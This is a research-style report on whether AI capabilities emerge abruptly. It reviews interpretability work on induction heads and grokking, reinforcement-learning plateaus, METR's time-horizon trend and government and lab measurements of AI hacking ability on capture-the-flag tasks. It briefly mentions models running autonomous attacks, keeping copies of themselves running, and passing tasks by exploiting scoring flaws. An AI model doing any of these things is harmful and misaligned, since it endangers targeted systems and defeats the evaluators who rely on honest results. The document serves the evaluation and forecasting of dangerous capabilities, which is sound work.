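Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use in a prediction. They copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. This alone recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could already do much of the computation the task required, but its heads had not yet learned to select the right tokens. In artificial tasks, longer inputs made learning more abrupt. With the longest inputs, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps unless the researchers directed their attention to the right part of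 the input.

This is the most direct evidence of real jumps in language models, but it is narrow. Each task was a single prompt, the skills were elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire harder skills in the same way.

The best-known earlier case, the formation of induction heads, is broader. An induction head is an attention head that finds the previous place where the current token occurred and predicts whatever came next there. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The advantage was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, while induction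 heads were forming, and then stayed there.

One-layer models cannot form these heads, and they did not show the gain until the researchers changed the architecture to make the heads possible. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the ability. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and is based on about 15 checkpoints per run.

The change was big enough to show up as a bump in the overall loss, so a real jump can affect much more than one narrow skill. But this one came 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, long before anyone would test that model for dangerous abilities.

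Later studies have examined the timing of induction head formation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measured how much more attention a head paid to the correct earlier token than to the wrong one. The heads formed as the loss fell, so the measure helped explain the jump but gave no clear advance warning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified model, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. *Beyond Induction Heads* studied a harder task, in which the model has to infer the task from examples, and reports several phases of learning with a different internal mechanism in each.

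### Progress behind a flat score

Grokking, first reported by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) in *Grokking*, is the clearest case of a gradual change underlying a sudden one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, but it failed on the rest until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

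Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did this. It turned each number into a set of angles and added the numbers by rotation, using only five frequencies. That gave them two ways to look for the method in earlier checkpoints:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the network's output that use the five frequencies. It falls as the rotation method starts to work.
- **Excluded loss** removes those parts and tests the network on the pairs it trained on. It rises as the network stops relying on memory.

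For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the rotation method alongside its memorised answers. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the test score stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network shed the memorised answers and the test score jumped. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak 2022) describes something similar in networks that learn whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd or even sum. The solution grows stronger throughout training, but neither loss nor error shows it.

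A measure like this would be valuable for dangerous capabilities, but nobody could have built Nanda and colleagues' version beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Even with the measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends on the training set-up. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without a penalty on large weights or a similar constraint, and with enough data the delay disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image and language tasks and removed it from arithmetic-like ones. Language models usually underfit their huge training sets, as Du and colleagues point out, whereas grokking starts from a network that has memorised its training set. Grokking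 shows that a model can progress steadily while its score stays flat, but it is weak evidence that frontier models learn this way.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If the model very rarely succeeds, training has almost nothing to reinforce, so long plateaus in performance are likely.

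*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports such plateaus in two model families. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to write programs for an artificial puzzle and for simulations of bouncing balls, and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on another version of the puzzle. In each case, the success rate stayed low for a long time, then rose abruptly. The paper presents this as evidence that models can discover new procedures through reinforcement learning. However, the graphs show the rate of fully correct solutions, which could hide partial progress.

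*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the pattern for a model trained on a mixture of short and long tasks. When each length is much harder than the one before, the model masters the short tasks, then gets almost no reward on the next length for a long time. Once it succeeds about 1% of the time, it masters that length quickly. During the plateau, practice on the short tasks keeps improving internal features that the longer tasks need. Long hacking tasks might be learned the same way, but a theorem can't show that they are.

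Other studies found less dramatic change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers counted regardless of format. The formatting effect was much larger, so an evaluator who accepted only correctly formatted answers would have overestimated the gain in reasoning. *ReJump* (2025) found that the way two Qwen3 models explored possible solutions changed progressively during training, but it used only four checkpoints, too few to tell a steady change from a sudden one.

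### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Sudden gains in separate skills can add up to a smooth fall in overall loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory of scaling on this idea, treating a model's knowledge as a set of small discrete units called quanta.

In a toy example, a model has ten skills to learn, and each piece of text calls for exactly one of them. The second skill comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The model masters a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples, so the second skill takes twice as much training data as the first and the tenth takes ten times as much.

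| Training data (units) = skills learned | Share of all text handled | Test of skill 7 | Test with equal parts on skills 3, 6 and 9 | Job that needs skills 3, 6 and 9 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 63% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 78% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 6 | 84% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 7 | 89% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 8 | 93% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
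| 9 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each skill arrives all at once, but adds less to the overall share than the one before. Skill 7 adds only five points. With thousands of skills, the steps would be too small to see. Michaud and colleagues showed that if the k-th skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss remaining after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α. Researchers measure the same kind of smooth power law in real models.

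Michaud and colleagues tested this theory on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, but the total loss fell smoothly. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes on real language, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. That fits the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, but it also fits a simpler theory in which learning is gradual throughout. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. They also note that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one run per size. Baherwani and colleagues' results from ten seeds partly address that concern, because abrupt learning recurred across runs, though at different times.

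The account has held up in part. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it accurately predicts how loss falls as models grow but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the account to derive a scaling law for training with limited text, arguing that repeating text does not add new rare skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. The paper cautions that a jump on a task doesn't show whether the model learned one reusable computation or several partial ones.

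Real jumps do occur, most clearly in one narrow skill during a single training run. Induction heads show that a jump can occasionally be broader. On broad benchmarks, the experiments found changes in the rate of improvement and chance differences between runs, but no case in which a large model gained a wide range of advanced abilities at once.

A serious attack is more like the last column of the table than like an average. It fails until the model has every skill the attack requires, and the model may learn the last one suddenly, at a time that depends partly on luck. An evaluator who tested skills 3, 6 and 9 separately would have known after six units of data that only one was missing.

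## Repeated tests of autonomous work

Frontier developers don't publish their checkpoints or train hundreds of copies of a model for comparison, so outsiders have to wait for each release and run the same tests on it. The best-known record of such tests comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. A model would have to work alone for hours to carry out a long attack or keep copies of itself running, though such work is not harmful in itself.

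### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

To get the human times, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

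METR then runs the model on the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold using a small practice set, then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and check that the token budget was large enough.

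The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and α are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon:

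80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/α)

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), and the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes instead of half an hour.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but this supports the trend less than two independent measurements would. In a January note, METR (2026) points out that the horizons are not independent because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. A model that gets better at very long tasks can even have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the curve becomes shallower.

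An agent's horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can therefore grow steadily even if success on a particular task changes suddenly.

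### Three doubling times

METR's 2025 paper found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test set for *Time Horizon 1.1* and reported a faster pace for recent models. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a still larger set and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

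| Published | Period covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 228 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 228 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | Latest update | Enlarged again | about 3.6 months |

This looks like a slope change, because horizons have grown faster across many models from several companies and the faster pace has lasted. But part of the change comes from the new tasks. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with either the 170-task or the 228-task set. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with the older set and 131 with the newer one. Nearly half of the drop from 196 to 131 days therefore comes from leaving out older models, and the rest comes mainly from changing the test. With the new set, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by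 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the originals.

A one-time jump in level could also produce a steeper line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an essay from August 2025, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. It noted that the data also fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by progress close to the historical pace.

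Later models make that less likely. In the January 2026 figures, the horizon is 121 minutes for o3 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about seven months later. Starting from o3, that is 1.4 doublings, or one about every five months, which is faster than the old seven-month pace. The intervals are wide (74 to 201 minutes for o3 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5), so this comparison alone can't settle the question. The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 is further evidence that the faster pace continued.

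The exact shape of the change is still unclear. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the January data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

Unreleased models offer another way to distinguish a jump from a change in slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main result was that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than with the time horizon.

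Mowshowitz adds that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and improved at the same rate before and after. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included. They show an increase in the rate of progress, which the release schedule had made look like a jump. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

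The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

AISI runs its own series of tests on its own tasks. On software tasks that would take a person about an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. METR's formula, with a slope of 1, converts a 5% success rate on one-hour tasks to a rough horizon of three minutes, and a 40% rate to one of 40 minutes. That is about 3.7 doublings in roughly a year and a half, or one about every five months. A shallower slope would imply faster growth.

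This supports the claim that progress since 2023 has been faster than a doubling every seven months. But two endpoints can't show whether the improvement was steady or came in one burst, and the conversion relies on an assumed slope that AISI did not measure.

### An apparent jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR measured Opus 4.6, which seemed well above the trend. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 293 minutes in METR's corrected figures. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months later and had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours.

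The increase from 293 to 719 is about 1.3 doublings (log₂(719/293)). With a doubling time of 4.3 months, two and a half months should have brought about 0.6 doublings (2.5/4.3). The extra 0.7 doublings, at 4.3 months each, put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of trend.

The size of that lead depends on which trend is used. Opus 4.6 was little more than one month ahead of the trend METR found for models since 2024, which has a doubling time of 89 days, but nearly six months ahead of the trend for the whole period, which has a doubling time of 196 days.

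The size of the apparent jump also depends on how METR fits the curve. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) reported in a technical note that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. Even if Opus 4.6's fell by the full 20%, the correction removed only about 0.2 doublings from the gap between the two models, so most of the apparent jump remained.

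Sampling error is a bigger problem. METR calculates its intervals by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random and fitting the curve again each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twice the length of any task in the set, since none is longer than 30 hours. Both models attempted the same tasks, and a set with unusually easy long tasks would raise both estimates, so the gap between them is probably less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest.

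The choice of tasks affects the result for Opus 4.6 even more than for other models. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models could have been trained on them. When METR left these tasks out, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 431 minutes, while those of other models generally changed by 5–10%. If the horizon of Opus 4.5 stayed near 293 minutes, the gap between the two models shrinks to just under 0.6 doublings, almost exactly what the trend would predict.

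Four tasks in machine-learning optimisation account for most of the difference. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at each task, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The scores are probably legitimate, according to the note, because Opus 4.6 also does well on optimisation problems elsewhere. If so, the rise in the overall figure mostly reflects a sharp improvement in one kind of work.

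Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted logistic curve shallower, which raises its estimates of success on long tasks. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results had improved.

The table compares these estimates with a trend that doubles every 4.3 months. It uses 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 throughout, although some of the changes would also alter that figure.

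| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon in minutes | Doublings since Opus 4.5 | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 719 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes removed | 540 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Private tasks only | 431 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 318 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 3,960 | 3.8 | 14 |

Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks in METR's set that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. But METR's data are poor evidence that the model was ahead of trend, because a continuation of the existing pace fits them almost as well.

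Results from later models would normally show whether the lead lasted, but the test set was nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has also relied on other evidence to assess individual models. It described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a "substantial step" above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

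The November 2026 update added longer tasks. Horizons measured on them aren't directly comparable with the 12-hour horizon measured for Opus 4.6, because METR's January revision showed that a new task set can cut one model's horizon by half and raise another's by half. An evaluator has to run old and new models on the same tasks before plotting a trend between them.

### A steady rate on an uncertain scale

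METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact, but completion times vary a lot between people. According to the March note, an estimated 80% or so of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the same share of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. This uncertainty matters most for long tasks. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

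ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis accounted for tasks with only a few human attempts, attempts that failed, and tasks no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

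The doubling time doesn't change if METR's estimates of task length are all wrong by the same factor, because the error affects all the models alike. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles. On a logarithmic graph, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same.

The height of the line does matter, though, to a defender waiting for models to reach a particular horizon. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 4.3 months, models could reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later than the graph shows. The same error would not change the rate of progress, so the rate is more useful than the level for judging whether progress is abrupt.

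An error that grows with task length would also change the trend's slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the others and the trend too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility and asked METR for the data. Noise in the long tasks' estimated lengths could have the opposite effect, because the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated. This would inflate the newest models' horizons. The March note suggests that correcting for noise could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction remains possible.

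A steady doubling time also doesn't show that every doubling is equally hard for a model to achieve.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and software can score the results. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions of the result. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of what they produced instead of scoring it automatically.

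The November 2026 update tested judgment more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers to use, and that staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind, and the grades are too coarse, for anyone to calculate a doubling time for judgment yet or tell whether it improves in jumps.

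Companies' records of their own work suggest that AI's time horizon on that work is much shorter than METR's graph implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their employees gave to AI. Faisal reports that Naam estimated the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's graph were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the graph would predict.

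The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam converted the models' scores on a general benchmark index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, this would cut its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. That could explain part of a 33-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

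If time horizons on everyday work are lengthening much more slowly than on tasks that software can check, the change in slope since 2023 applies mainly to the software-checked tasks. These include many hacking tasks, since a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, so evaluators measure time horizons for hacking separately.

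## Repeated tests on self-contained hacking tasks

Most hacking tests of AI models use capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from security competitions. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness that the model must find and exploit to read the flag. A program checks the answer, so it is clear whether an attempt succeeded, but a model that gets most of the way to the flag scores the same as one that makes no progress.

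AISI has a suite of 96 self-contained hacking tasks. They cover skills such as finding flaws in websites, breaking weak encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). Each task tests a single skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across several machines.

### Four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the numbers for the 70 tasks it uses to compare new models with old ones.

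| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are loose. In its Trends Report, AISI described apprentice tasks as needing less than one year of experience.

In late 2023 the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. That figure rose to just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert task. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could do so before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

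The first completion of an expert task by any AI does not necessarily mean that capability rose suddenly, because it takes only one success. A model that makes ten attempts at each of eight expert tasks gets 80 chances. With an average success rate of 1%, it has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^80).

The invented example below shows how steady progress can produce such a milestone. A typical task takes a person five minutes at the lowest level, and each level takes six times as long as the one before it, up to 18 hours for an expert task. The model's 50% time horizon quadruples from row to row, and its success rate follows METR's curve with a slope of 1.

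| Time horizon | Non-expert | Apprentice | Practitioner | Expert | Chance of at least one expert success in 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 29% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 minutes | 62% | 21% | 4% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 32 minutes | 86% | 52% | 15% | 3% | 90% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 96% | 81% | 42% | 11% | over 99% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 99% | 94% | 74% | 32% | over 99% |

Success rates rise at one difficulty level after another, even though the model improves at a constant rate. By the time it succeeds on half of the apprentice tasks, it has very probably completed at least one expert task, which is close to what AISI saw in 2025. Anyone tracking the apprentice and practitioner scores would have had plenty of warning before the first expert success.

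The following year is harder to explain by steady progress. With a slope of 1, the odds of success (successes per failure) double whenever the horizon doubles. Going from 3% to 73% multiplies the odds by about 90, which takes six and a half doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, which gives only about two and a half doublings in a year.

Part of the difference may come from the test conditions. The 73% comes from attempts of up to 50 million tokens, whereas AISI gave the older models it tested 2.5 million on the easier levels. A steeper curve would also require fewer doublings, and an average over so few expert tasks is imprecise. Even so, expert scores seem to have risen faster than the earlier trend would predict.

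Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for security risks, found a similar pattern in its own tasks, which it keeps private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes steady improvement on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On the hard tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. If "near zero" means 3%, the odds of success doubled more than five times in about five months.

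The hard tasks require a model to combine several weaknesses or analyse an undocumented system, so a single missing skill could keep the score at zero. But the scaffolds also changed between measurements, and Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools. The result is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the models. The cause may hardly matter to a defender, though, since attackers can improve their scaffolds too.

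### AISI's cyber time horizons

A time horizon puts tasks of all difficulties on one scale, which avoids having scores level off at one difficulty while they rise sharply at another. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

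AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time. The November 2025 estimate was eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, which AISI described as an acceleration.

The two figures can both be right because they cover different periods. AISI's published eight-month trend runs from early 2023 to mid-2025 and is meant as an upper bound. The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. An eight-month doubling time gives about 3.5 doublings from early 2023 to mid-2025. If 1.7 of those came after late 2024, at the faster pace, the remaining 1.8 took about 20 months, or 11 months each. On this reading, hacking ability began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared, as results on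 METR's software tasks also suggest. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for almost the same period, again at 80% reliability.

To check whether any single model was responsible for the 4.7-month figure, AISI left out each model in turn and refitted the trend. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. This check can't reveal a problem with the tasks, however, because every model attempts the same ones. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. If those six are unusually easy for AI, the strongest models' estimated horizons are too long and the trend is too steep.

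Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, and both were well above the eight-month and 4.7-month trend lines. AISI later described their results as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

The size of the jump is hard to establish because the two models rarely failed even the longest tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of these on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A time horizon is estimated from where a model starts to fail. If a model hardly ever fails on the longest tasks, which take up to 12 hours, the fitted curve can drop almost anywhere beyond that length, so the upper end of the error range becomes very large. The results can show that these models are above the trend line, but they can't reliably show how many months ahead they are.

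AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate a horizon. In July 2026, AISI estimated the horizon of frontier models at roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens, compared with about two hours under the usual limit.

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the old trend or the start of a faster one. Models from two companies exceeded the old trend in the same month, which makes a fluke in one model's results a less likely explanation, but both companies could have made the same one-time gain. Testing later models could settle the question only if the tasks were longer.

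Although the horizon is rising, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator who follows a handful of tasks will therefore see some abilities appear and then disappear, even as the average climbs.

### Why other estimates of the horizon differ

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early attempt to apply METR's method to hacking. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work personally, used more than 500 tasks from five collections. The shortest were single commands that take an expert about a second, and the longest was a competition problem that took the first team to solve it 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts six minutes, and this task length had doubled about every five months since 2019.

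Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published a larger study in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. The study found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had horizons of about three hours. Both models were above both trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's AI newsletter. So hacking ability may already have been ahead of its trend two months before Mythos Preview.

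| Series | Period | Reliability | Doubling time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 8 months | over an hour in mid-2025 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 6 minutes in mid-2025 |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | about 3 hours in early 2026 |
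| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | about 3 hours in early 2026 |

In mid-2025, AISI's 50% horizon was at least ten times as long as the one Peters found. Models can't have been ten times better at hacking in one laboratory than in another, so the difference must come mainly from the tests.

The short horizon is most likely due to how Peters set the human times. For the hardest collection, Peters used the time at which the first team solved each problem in the original competition. These were some of the best teams in the world, racing one another, and their members often worked in parallel, so a problem that would take an ordinary professional ten hours might count as a one-hour task. Peters also used these times to guide the AI-assisted estimates for the other competition problems, and agrees that these fast times could explain much of the short horizon. The models were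 also limited to one attempt at each task and at most 25 tool calls.

As with METR's tasks, underestimating the human time for every task by the same factor lowers the trend line without changing its slope, so two studies' horizons can differ tenfold even if their doubling times are similar. Using an 80% threshold instead of a 50% one also changes the horizon much more than the doubling time.

The gap between the Peters and Lyptus results shows how much the method matters. At one doubling every five months, a horizon of six minutes in June 2025 should have grown to about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus found three hours, ten times as long. A graph joining the two studies would show a large jump, nearly all of it caused by differences in the tasks, the human times and the limits on the models.

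However, the doubling times agree less well than they seem to. The five-month doubling time in the Peters study covers 2019 to 2025, so the nearest comparison is the 9.8 months that Lyptus found since 2019, which is about twice as long. The two differ mostly on the oldest models. If the horizon was six minutes in mid-2025 and had doubled every five months, GPT-2's horizon in late 2019 would have been a few hundredths of a second, which is shorter than any task in the study. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds. Peters had no results for the two oldest models on the competition problems and gave them zeros. The study also included no models released between March 2022 and June 2024, because companies had withdrawn public access to many of them, including GPT-4. Its trend line is therefore poor evidence about whether progress before 2024 was steady.

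The comparisons for the recent period are better. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, and AISI found 4.7 months since late 2024, using different tasks and different experts. In both series, the long-run doubling time is about 1.7 times the recent one. The Peters and Lyptus results are not independent confirmations, because Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that a grant for moving into AI safety research led to the founding of Lyptus.

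### Cybench and the shape of a percentage score

The most familiar graph of AI hacking ability shows scores on Cybench, a public collection of 40 problems from professional-level competitions. The best score was about 10% in early 2024. Most models still scored below 25% late that year, but scores had climbed to 82% by November 2025. Irregular places the turning point in the second half of 2025.

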